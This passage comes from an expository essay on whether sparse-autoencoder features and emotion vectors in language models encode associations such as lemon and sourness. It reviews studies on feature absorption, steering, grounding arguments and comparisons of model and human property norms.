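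One of their examples seems to conflict with the view, because the name of an appliance and a word for a sensation share one feature. The feature, two thirds of the way through Gemma 2 9B, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold" together. But it may act late in the computation, when the model has already linked freezers with cold and is choosing among words on that topic. The feature's weights can't show what activated it.

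### How well SAEs separate concepts

Fereidouni and colleagues tested monosemanticity by comparing SAE features with the model's own units, meaning the individual numbers in its activity. They used Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and five sets of texts with labels, such as news articles sorted into four topics. For each unit they estimated how its activity is distributed on each of the $k$ classes, and computed

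$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

Here $f_i$ is the distribution for class $i$, $M$ is the average of the distributions, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit's distributions are identical for every class and 1 if they don't overlap. On the news articles, the average score was 0.366 for the model's own units, 0.650 for the smaller SAE and 0.709 for the larger.

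On texts sorted by six emotions, the scores were only 0.322, 0.431 and 0.446. The two SAEs did worse here than on any other set, and quadrupling the number of features hardly helped. Emotions may share a tone that the SAEs don't separate out. The labels may also explain the low scores, since a sentence can express both sadness and fear but gets only one label.

Suppressing concepts gave a similarly mixed result. One method weakens a feature only when its activity is typical of the target concept. In 38 of 40 comparisons, this method removed the concept more selectively when applied to SAE features than to the model's own units. When Fereidouni and colleagues set whole features to zero instead, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40, so many of them evidently still served more than one concept.

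### Splitting, absorption and composition

Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and this choice affects which features it finds. In a larger SAE, a broad feature often splits into several finer ones. In earlier work, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. A lemon feature might likewise split into features for lemons in recipes, lemon trees and lemon scent.

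Splitting a concept into several features makes it look narrower than it is. Someone who steers with the lemon-tree feature may find no sourness in the output and conclude that the model doesn't link lemons with taste, even though it does so through the recipe feature.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a less obvious problem when they looked for SAE features that track a word's first letter, which they chose because the right answer is always known. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which the model could spell. A feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with that of a probe for "starts with S".

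This is about a fifth of the cosine for the main S feature. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on the word as the main feature normally is, so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues say that the specific feature has absorbed the general one. The label "starts with S" overstates what the general feature covers, since the feature doesn't activate on some of those words, and the label "short" leaves out the spelling information that its feature also carries.

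Chanin and colleagues traced the cause of absorption in a toy example with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the SAE learned the sum of both directions for the specific feature and left the general one inactive whenever the specific one was present. The training objective rewards this because it requires one fewer active feature. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

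The lemon feature could absorb sourness in the same way if the model represents sourness whenever it represents lemons. The lemon feature would then point partly towards sourness, as in the earlier example of a merged feature, and the sourness feature would not activate on "lemon". The pressure to merge is probably weaker than for "short", which always starts with S, because lemons also appear in texts about trees and soap.

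In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) question whether an SAE of any size finds canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. To test completeness, they trained their attention on eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an added feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it supplies something that was missing, and if it makes the reconstruction worse, it mostly duplicates what was already there.

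In the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768. A search for a sourness feature could therefore fail just because the SAE is too small. The lemon feature would then appear to have no link to sourness, and its associations would seem narrower than they are.

To see whether features break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a first one. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check their descriptions of the parts, they asked another language model to use the descriptions to pick the original feature from five candidates. It picked correctly 73 per cent of the time, against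 20 per cent by chance. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete.

People associate Germany and science with Einstein, so this feature's direction contains associations. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which can merge directions that the model keeps separate, as in the earlier example of lemon and sourness, so the feature may not support the shared-direction view. The merged properties needn't even be correlated. With three colours and three shapes, the penalty favours an SAE with nine features, one for each combination, over an SAE with six separate features, because the first needs only one active feature for a blue square and the second needs two. This merging makes a feature look narrower than it is, because its direction combines several things under a single label such as "Einstein".

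The claim that each feature stands for one thing is hard to defend for SAE features, because whether a feature stands for one thing depends on the size of the SAE. The claim could still be true of the directions the model itself uses, but a clean label on an SAE feature would be poor evidence for that.

### Features that miss cases

Absorption is one reason a feature may not activate on a text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such misses are, whatever their cause. They collected 15 passages that activate a feature, had a language model write 10 similar ones, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. They didn't give the language model a description of the feature, so a badly written label couldn't distort the result.

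Their main test used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features they could evaluate scored well. But of the 1,347 that an automatic test rated highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

To check whether the new passages were just bad imitations, human judges compared them with the originals without knowing where any passage came from. They rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that had activated it. Most of the failures were therefore not due to bad imitation.

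Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. These figures may be too high, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that need a long context.

Low sensitivity makes a feature look broader than it is. It also weakens negative results. If the sourness feature does not activate on a passage about lemons, the model may not have linked lemons to sourness, or it may have represented sourness without activating that feature.

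### Steering one concept and measuring the others

If each concept has its own features, one might expect to be able to change one concept without affecting the others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using sentences whose concepts they controlled. They generated about 383,000 sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also set how strongly two of these were correlated, for example by making most science sentences positive. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activity of two open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, as the models processed the sentences.

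Judged by activity, the features looked well separated. Most tracked only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features, and a probe needed at least ten of them before adding more stopped helping much. Then Mueller and colleagues steered. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, they chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on it, set it to five times its maximum, and used probes on the last layer to measure what changed. They define selectivity as

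$$S_i = \frac{|\Delta \log p(z_i)|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta \log p(z_j)|},$$

where $z_i$ is the value they meant to change and the sum runs over all values of the other three concepts. In Gemma 2 2B with the standard kind of SAE, the average selectivity was 0.25. At that level, the side effects together are four times as large as the intended effect. Since there are seven to nine other values, a typical side effect is about half the size of the intended one.

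Selectivity for this SAE was the same whether the correlation between concepts in its training sentences was 0.1 or 0.9. The SAE was unlikely to merge the concepts at 0.1, so merging is probably not the main cause of the side effects. The probes aren't an obvious cause either, because each performed at chance on the concepts it wasn't trained for.

But side effects also appeared between concepts that people hardly associate, such as tense and domain. So a change in taste after steering with a lemon feature doesn't by itself establish an association, since strong steering may also change many unrelated things.

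Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1. They conclude that the features act on separate subspaces, with cosines near zero, and can nevertheless affect the same concepts. In principle this must be possible, since the lemon chain above works with a cosine of exactly zero. Additivity is weak evidence that the directions are separate, though. If a later layer reads a concept along $r$, steering with $a\,d_1$ and $b\,d_2$ together changes its reading by

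$$r \cdot (a\,d_1 + b\,d_2) = a\,(r \cdot d_1) + b\,(r \cdot d_2),$$

which is the sum of the separate effects whatever the cosine between $d_1$ and $d_2$. The experiment shows that features which look separate by their activity can have mixed effects, but it leaves open whether overlap or later computation mixes them.

### One feature, several effects

The chain also suggests that a feature's effect should depend on the text around it. The lemon feature should make "sour" more likely in a recipe and "yellow" more likely in a description of a still life. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied how much a single feature's effects vary. They used three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. They removed each feature they tested in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the logits of all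 words changed.

At the layer of the SAE, removing a feature always subtracts the same direction, in a larger or smaller amount. Attention and the later layers then transform this fixed change in ways that depend on the context. With $v_i$ for the direction of the change in logits in context $i$, scaled to length 1, the average agreement over $n$ contexts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

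$C$ is 1 if removing the feature always moves the logits in the same direction. If $C$ is low, the effects may still lie in a space of a few dimensions, or they may scatter with no simple pattern. Hoang and colleagues tested for each of these possibilities.

The features most like a lemon feature came from a task about facts, in which the aim is to change the country that the model assigns to a city without changing the city's language or continent. The results were:

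| Kind of SAE | Features with enough evidence | Effects in a few dimensions | Effects in one consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 1,078 (14.0%) | 5 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 424 (36.3%) | 14 |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 530 (30.3%) | 6 |

When a feature's effects had a structure, it usually spanned several directions. Most of the remaining features had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns. Features for tasks such as copying a word from the prompt were even less regular. Only three of the 239 selected had effects in one consistent direction, which makes sense because the word to copy changes each time.

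These results are evidence against the idea that a feature has one fixed effect on the output. They fit well with the view that associations are separate features linked by computation, but they don't rule out shared directions. A lemon direction could contain a fixed amount of sourness that later layers use only when the text concerns taste, and its effects would still vary. The study also covers only one layer of one small model.

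### Removing the overlap

Since either view can explain a change in taste after steering, the disagreement has to turn on what carries the change. Suppose the lemon and sourness directions do overlap, with a cosine of 0.3. One can remove the overlap by subtracting the sourness component from the lemon direction:

$$d' = d - (d \cdot s)\,s = d - 0.3s.$$

The new direction is at right angles to sourness, since $d' \cdot s = 0.3 - 0.3 = 0$. If the association lies in the overlap, steering along $d'$ should no longer make the model describe milk as sour. If the association instead comes from the chain, the later unit reads along $d$, and $d' \cdot d = 1 - 0.09 = 0.91$. Steering along $d'$ therefore gives that unit 91 per cent of the input that steering along $d$ would, so it still writes sourness into the stream.

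Chanin and colleagues carried out this kind of removal on their spelling example. Setting the "short" feature to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter of "short" far more than removing any other feature did. The feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but once they removed that component, the rest of the feature no longer had a significant effect on the answer.

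## The view that models hold word associations without grounding

A model trained only on text has never tasted a lemon. It has learned to predict sentences about sour lemons, milk that has gone sour and people with sour faces. On a sceptical view, its representation of sourness therefore records how people use the word "sour" and nothing about the taste. This doubt applies whether that representation is part of the lemon direction or a separate feature.

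### Concepts built from perception

This view is based on grounded cognition, a family of theories in which the brain represents concepts partly with the systems it uses to perceive, act and feel. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou set out an influential version in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999). In his account, when someone eats a lemon, the brain keeps a partial record of its state while seeing, smelling and tasting it. Many such records form what he calls a simulator. Thinking about lemons later means running the simulator, which partly re-enacts the earlier states with no lemon present.

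Abstract concepts work similarly on this theory, but their simulations combine physical events with introspective ones. The concept of justice might draw on the sight of a courtroom and the anger of having been cheated.

Barsalou (2003) contrasts re-enactment with theories in which the brain converts sensory states into a different kind of representation, such as a list of features. For a lemon, the list might be "fruit, yellow, sour". An SAE also turns a model's activity into a list of features. If Barsalou is right about people, a model's lemon feature would differ in kind from the human concept, even if it were well linked to a sourness feature.

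Some of the support for this view comes from brain research. Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller found in 2004 that action words activate brain areas that control movement. This activity could be part of understanding the word or only a result of it, and researchers still dispute how much of a concept depends on it.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them, and not just to the people who read its output. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Codebreakers do decipher ancient languages, but they already know another language and have experience of the world.

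In his proposed solution, people first form iconic representations, which are copies of what reaches the senses and are enough to judge how alike two horses look. They then learn to reduce these to categorical representations, which keep only what distinguishes a horse from, say, a mule. Once some words name these categories, other words can get their meaning from descriptions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". Someone who knows mandarins by sight and lemons by taste could learn roughly what a yuzu is from a sentence.

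Harnad aimed the argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He did not count neural networks among these, and suggested them as the mechanism that learns the categories. However, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that an analogous problem arises for language models trained only on text. Their vectors are less arbitrary than dictionary entries because related words get similar vectors, but that similarity also comes from text.

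A little algebra shows what similarity leaves open. Suppose that text determines only the dot products between word vectors. For any rotation or reflection $Q$ of the space,

$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,v = u \cdot v,$$

so one can turn the whole arrangement without changing any relation between two words. The relations among "sour", "sweet" and "lemon" then can't determine by themselves which direction goes with which sensation. Something other than text has to fix at least a few of the vectors.

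Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a more general argument. They define meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is an intent a speaker can use $e$ to convey. Intents usually concern something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. Training text contains many examples of $e$ and none of $i$. They conclude that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, however much it gets.

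Their illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict the replies well enough to take over one side of the small talk. But when the woman on the other island sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how to improve it, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, and can only send back something encouraging. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help her.

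The view has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 and got a useless reply, but current models answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller also expected that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies, whereas current models evidently generalise. These results don't refute their claim about meaning, because it follows from their definition of meaning.

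The argument, though, covers only systems trained purely to predict text. On this view, a model could still learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from conversations that record whether the speakers understood each other. Many current models have also been trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers. Photographs could teach a model the color of a lemon, though neither kind of training would supply its taste.

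### What text can supply

Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, denies that ChatGPT understands language, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, a connection between words and things through the senses and movement. But in the dialogue with GPT-4 that makes up the paper, he concedes that the model is quite capable of finding and explaining the connotations of words, and that this requires only verbal ability. The sourness that people link with lemons is close to a connotation, so on his account a model could have the association without any grounding.

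*Understanding AI* (2024) goes further and argues that language models already have an elementary semantic grounding, partly because large amounts of text somehow mirror the world. For example, people write about adding sugar to lemonade because lemons are sour. A model that predicts sentences about food well probably has to order foods roughly by sourness, and that ordering can help it predict sentences that nobody has written before. Anyone who can taste could connect the whole scale to sensation by trying two or three of the foods.

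Bender and Koller discuss the related case of translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. They say that if such systems became accurate, this would show that translation does not require understanding meaning. One could equally conclude that a system can use structure learned from text to do much of what people expected to require meaning.

Part of this dispute is over what counts as understanding, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* drops the word for that reason. Another part can be measured, because if a model's associations come from wording alone, they should follow what people write even where it differs from what people experience. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs as a case where words and things may have different distributions, presumably because people seldom write that a dog has four legs.

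### Which properties come to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared what people and models freely associate with a word. They used property generation, a psychology method in which participants list the properties, situations or associations a word brings to mind. They gave this task to 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using materials from two earlier studies of people.

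One of these, by Harpaintner and colleagues (2018), covered 296 abstract German words. The models received English translations of 293 of them and listed four properties for each. The instructions included an example for "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, sorted the answers into four categories: sensorimotor (like "hug"), social (like "friends"), internal state (like "joy") and verbal association (like "sun").

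Averaged over ten runs, this gives the share $m_c(w)$ of a model's answers about the word $w$ that fall into category $c$. The study with people supplies the matching share $p_c(w)$. The score is the correlation between the two across words, averaged over the categories:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c} \mathrm{corr}_w\big(m_c(w),\, p_c(w)\big).$$

A model that lists the right number of emotions overall can still score badly if it lists them for the wrong words.

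The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored about 0.37, while the estimated agreement between two panels of people is about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Larger models did not reliably score higher, since Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters and 0.20 with 27 billion. The models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer internal states and emotions. They gave about as many sensorimotor properties as people, but the correlations for that category were only 0.19 to 0.35, so they often gave these properties for different words than people did. The models agreed with one another much more than with people.

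The other materials come from a study by Kelly and colleagues (2024), in which people gave clues to help a partner guess a word. Chlapanis and colleagues used its 236 abstract words, half of them about emotions, and asked the models to give five clues for each word. The best model scored 0.33 according to the main text and 0.36 according to the appendix, against a human ceiling of 0.91. The instructions were not to list whatever comes to mind, such as "cat" for "dog", so the models' low scores are not limited to free association. Translation is also unlikely to be the main cause, because these instructions and words were in English.

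It is less clear that the models rely on word associations in the sceptic's sense. The "verbal association" category in the Harpaintner scheme includes both things loosely connected with a word and abstract properties of the concept it names. "Fairness" as a property of justice would probably count. An excess in this category could therefore mean that models define words in abstract terms, rather than that they repeat words that tend to occur nearby.

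The sorting model is unlikely to explain the result, because when people recoded the answers of three models, the average score changed by only about 0.014. The sorting model did agree with a human annotator less often (on 67 per cent of answers) than two human coders agreed with each other in the original study (77 per cent).

The human ceiling needs more care, because it compares the averages of whole panels, and averaging removes much of what is peculiar to each person. One person would score far lower. In the Kelly study, about $N = 30$ people described each word, and two such panels would correlate at $R = 0.909$. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the reliability of an average to the number of people in it, gives the correlation between two individuals:

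$$\rho = \frac{R}{N - (N-1)R} = \frac{0.909}{30 - 29 \times 0.909} \approx 0.25.$$

One person's answers should then correlate with the panel average at about $\sqrt{\rho R} = \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.909} \approx 0.48$. This figure is rough because it treats people as interchangeable, but it seems a fairer standard for a single model. Even the best model scores below it, although its answers are averaged over ten runs.

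"Lemon" is a concrete word, and the models did better on 119 concrete words from the Kelly study, scoring from 0.29 to 0.53. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. The ceiling for these concrete words is still far higher (the appendix gives both 0.92 and 0.97). But by the calculation above, a single person would score between 0.5 and 0.7, so the best models come close to an individual on these words.

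If a lack of sensory input causes the gap, models trained on images should do better. The 21 models include Qwen3 and Qwen3-VL, a version that also takes images, at two sizes:

| Correlation with people | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3-VL 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, Harpaintner words | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Listing, concrete Kelly words | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Rating, sensory scales | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

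The image versions do no better on abstract words, hardly better on concrete ones, and worse at rating words on sensory scales. The versions may differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that pictures alone would close the gap.

### Asking for ratings directly

A model might list few emotions because it has little information about which words are emotional, or because it doesn't use that information when it makes a list. To separate these possibilities, Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate 751 English nouns. People had already rated these nouns in a study by Troche and colleagues (2017) on 14 dimensions, including colour, taste or smell, emotion, morality and time. For each dimension, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement such as "I relate this word with human emotion."

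The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The human ceiling is about 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix. The difference may come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula once, since doubling the size of a panel would raise a reliability of 0.78 to $2 \times 0.78 / 1.78 \approx 0.88$. The best model is about 0.13 or 0.02 below the human ceiling, depending on which figure is used.

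Larger models scored much higher on the sensory scales. Gemma 3 rose from −0.09 with 4 billion parameters to 0.33 with 12 billion and 0.70 with 27 billion, and Llama 3.1 rose from −0.16 to 0.73. Larger models may learn more from text about how things look and taste. They may also have memorized more of the published ratings, which could well be in their training data. Scores on self-motion, the only scale about movement, did not improve in this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the sensory scales but only 0.12 on self-motion. Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models match people less well on sensory and motor ratings than on others.

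A model's good ratings show that text contains enough information to reproduce most of the pattern in people's ratings, and that a model can have an association even when it fails to list the property. They don't refute the sceptic, who can reply that a model learns from text which words people connect with taste.

### Features that follow the ratings

Chlapanis and colleagues then looked for this information inside the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, which have published SAEs. They started with 426 nouns from other sets of norms, including the Lancaster and Glasgow norms. Of these, 110 scored high on sensory or bodily experience, 102 on internal states and 102 on social content. The other 112 were abstract words for comparison.

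For each noun, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote ten sentences ending in that word, phrased so that a reader could easily guess it. One sentence for "surprise" was about someone who thinks everybody has forgotten their birthday until people jump out of the dark. The researchers deleted the final noun and ran Gemma on the rest. They recorded each feature's activity at the last remaining token, where the model is about to produce the missing word, and took the median over each noun's sentences. A feature became a candidate for a category if its median was above zero for at least five of that category's nouns.

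The instructions to Gemini gave a theme such as "visual perception" for most of the nouns, so a feature could become a candidate by responding to the theme of the sentences. The next step partly removes this weakness, because its prompts only asked Gemma to list properties of each of Troche's 751 nouns. The researchers then correlated each candidate's activity at the end of the prompt with people's ratings.

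For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, but correlations were lower for space, quantity and time. The smaller model's own ratings on the sensory scales were unrelated to people's (a correlation of −0.09), yet one of its features correlated with people's sensory ratings at 0.58.

An automatic description of that feature reads "Edible foods and gustatory/oral content". Foods get high ratings for taste and smell, so a feature that detects food would correlate with those ratings without representing any taste. It could be as active on plain rice as on lemons. The feature offered for self-motion seems to be about forceful or momentous events, and the one for time about advantages and setbacks. These are the best features on a public website that covers only some layers, so the best ones overall may be cleaner. But Chlapanis and colleagues say that some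 of the features they steered with are also active on words outside their dimension, and that the features seem to capture broader patterns of meaning.

### Picking the best of many features

Anyone who tries thousands of features and reports the best one will get some correlation by luck. To avoid using the test set to discover features, Chlapanis and colleagues chose the candidates with words from other norms, but they do not state how many of the 426 nouns also appear among the 751. More importantly, they picked the best candidate for each dimension by its correlation on the 751 nouns and reported that same correlation. They did not test the chosen features on held-out words or report a baseline with shuffled ratings.

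The size of the effect is possible to estimate. If $m$ features have nothing to do with the ratings, the largest of their correlations over $n$ nouns will be roughly

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 features, a number chosen for illustration, and 751 nouns, the formula gives about 0.16. It assumes that the nouns are independent and that feature activity is well-behaved, but nouns come in groups such as fruits and animals, and most features are inactive on most nouns. If the nouns carry only as much information as 100 independent ones would, the figure rises to about 0.43, and even then luck alone would not explain correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

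Choosing the highest-scoring features can also inflate a real correlation. If the true correlation is 0.6, the standard error over 751 nouns is about $(1 - 0.6^2)/\sqrt{751} \approx 0.023$. The highest score among 100 equally good features would be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, or roughly 0.66. The reported values are therefore probably somewhat too high, but not by enough to overturn the result. One could check this by choosing the features on half the nouns and scoring them on the other half, or by repeating the whole search many times with the ratings shuffled among the words.

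*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) treats this as a general weakness of research on SAEs. It describes correlation with labels as the most direct way to choose features, but one made much less reliable by the number of comparisons. The paper instead uses knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that keep the relations among them but have no link of their own to the label. The method selects a feature only if it clearly outperforms its copy, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features.

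An SAE may not need to learn meaningful features to produce such correlations, and neither knockoffs nor shuffled ratings would rule this out. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones on standard tests, including tests of how interpretable the features are and how well they predict labels. So a feature that tracks taste ratings is good evidence that the model's activity contains this information, but weaker evidence that the model has a unit for taste. Repeating the Gemma search on a partly frozen SAE would show how much of the correlation depends on the SAE's training.

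Steering could in principle provide stronger evidence. Chlapanis and colleagues clamped one feature at a time in the smaller Gemma model, usually at twice its typical activity on the noun that activated it most, and repeated the listing task with the Harpaintner words. The share of answers in the expected category rose every time:

| Feature | Category expected to grow | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Sensorimotor | 5.3% |
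| Motor | Sensorimotor | 4.7% |
| Internal | Internal state and emotion | 9.4% |
| Social | Social | 14.7% |
| Magnitude | Verbal association | 1.7% |

The gains are hard to compare because the steering strengths differed. They steered the internal feature at half the usual strength, since the model stopped following instructions properly at full strength. The magnitude gain is also about as small as the differences between the automatic coder and a human one. They treat steering only as a sanity check, because forcing a feature to a high value overrides the model's ordinary processing. They also report no run with an unrelated feature. That comparison would be useful, since Mueller and colleagues found that steering one concept also changes others that people hardly associate with it.

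### Available and used information

According to Chlapanis and colleagues, listing and rating differ because a model can recover how emotional a word is when the question mentions emotion, but doesn't use this information in a human-like way when it describes the word freely.

Their experiments support the distinction without fully isolating it, because the two tasks used different words. The Harpaintner words are all abstract, while Troche's run from concrete to abstract, and correlations are higher over a wider range. Suppose a model's ratings correlate with people's at $r = 0.76$ over all the nouns, and the abstract nouns have only half the spread, so that $u = 0.5$. With the same accuracy, the correlation over the abstract nouns alone would be

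$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}} = \frac{0.38}{\sqrt{0.42 + 0.14}} \approx 0.50.$$

The choice of words could therefore explain some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.37, but probably not all of it, since people's answers for the abstract words still differ reliably from one word to the next. Having each model rate the same words and list their properties would show how much of the drop remains.

The lists may also reflect a style of answering. Companies train chat models to give informative answers, so a model may list "fairness" rather than "anger" as a property of justice even if it represents both. If so, the missing emotions should appear when a prompt asks the model to answer as an ordinary person would but doesn't mention emotions.

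A lemon feature could therefore be linked to sourness in a way that shows when the model is asked directly, even if the model seldom mentions sourness when it describes lemons unprompted. The sceptic is right that people don't show this pattern, at least for abstract words. But a model can also use information without mentioning it. Emotion vectors, for example, influence which activities a model prefers.

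## Evidence on feelings

Emotions are a good place to look for associations inside a model because researchers have already extracted directions for many of them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from "happy" and "calm" to "grief-stricken" and "worn out". They tested when each direction is active and how it changes the model's output, but they leave open whether the model feels anything.

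### Vectors made from stories

Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts itself. For each emotion, it wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about fear had to convey it through the character's actions, words, thoughts, physical sensations and body language, and through the surroundings.

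The team then ran the model on every story and averaged its activity from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The raw vector $u_e$ for an emotion $e$ is the average over its stories minus the average over the stories for all 171 emotions. The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the subtraction removes most of the activity due to the topics.

The raw vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded the model's activity on neutral dialogues, such as requests for code or for historical facts, and found the principal components $p_1, \dots, p_K$ that together explain half of the variance in that activity. The final emotion vector leaves out whatever lies along these components:

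$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k.$$

The qualitative findings were the same without this step.

The cleaning can remove only what varies among neutral dialogues. These differ in subject and format, but none of them describe trembling hands. If the stories about fear mention trembling more often than the other stories do, the vector will still encode trembling.

### Trembling and tears

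The dot product of an emotion vector with a word's output direction gives roughly how much the vector changes that word's logit. Sofroniew and colleagues list the five words or word pieces promoted most by each of 12 of their emotion vectors. The "sad" vector promotes "tears" and "crying" as well as "grief" and "lonely". The "afraid" and "nervous" vectors both promote "trem", presumably the start of "tremble", and the "surprised" vector promotes "stamm", as in "stammer". So emotions are linked to their bodily signs, at least in vectors made this way.

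The emotion vectors may encode physical sensations because of the stories used to compute them. A writer who is told to use physical sensations and can't use the word "afraid" will describe trembling hands. The "afraid" vector will then contain some of the trembling direction even if the model represents fear and trembling separately, just as a "lemon" vector can contain some of the sourness direction.

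*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats the procedure with the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. It uses 205,200 new stories that Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the original prompt. In Gemma, the top five words for "afraid" are all forms of "panic" and "paranoia", and those for "sad" include "loneliness" and "depression" but no words about tears. Bodily signs in the stories are therefore not enough to put words for them at the top of the list, though some still appear, such as "beaming" for "proud". This evidence is limited because five words is a short list and Gemma's lists contain more fragments and unrelated words than Claude's.

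The link between fear and the body is clearer in the texts that activate Gemma's vectors. Hollowell ran all 171 vectors over 47,274 documents, including web text and chat logs, and collected the 20 strongest passages for each. The lists for the 16 vectors related to fear have 320 entries but only 72 distinct peaks, many of them on words for bodily reactions. "Frightened" and "scared" share 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell compares the family to a single "racing-heart detector".

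This is evidence for the first meaning of "encodes", in which a feature is also active on something other than its named concept. The documents were not written for the study, so the vectors respond to bodily language outside the stories too. But the vectors were built from stories full of such language, which may be the source of the link. One could test this by rebuilding the vectors from stories that also ban physical sensations. Sofroniew and colleagues have a second set of vectors that might also work, made from dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, which have less reason to describe the body. On text that implies an emotion, the activity of these vectors agreed well with that of the story vectors (an average $r^2$ of 0.66). If they also promote "trem" and "tears", the story prompt is less likely to be the cause.

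The same method should work for states of the body. Sofroniew and colleagues say it could extract many other concepts, including hunger and physical soreness. They chose emotions because AI assistants express them much more often than hunger or fatigue.

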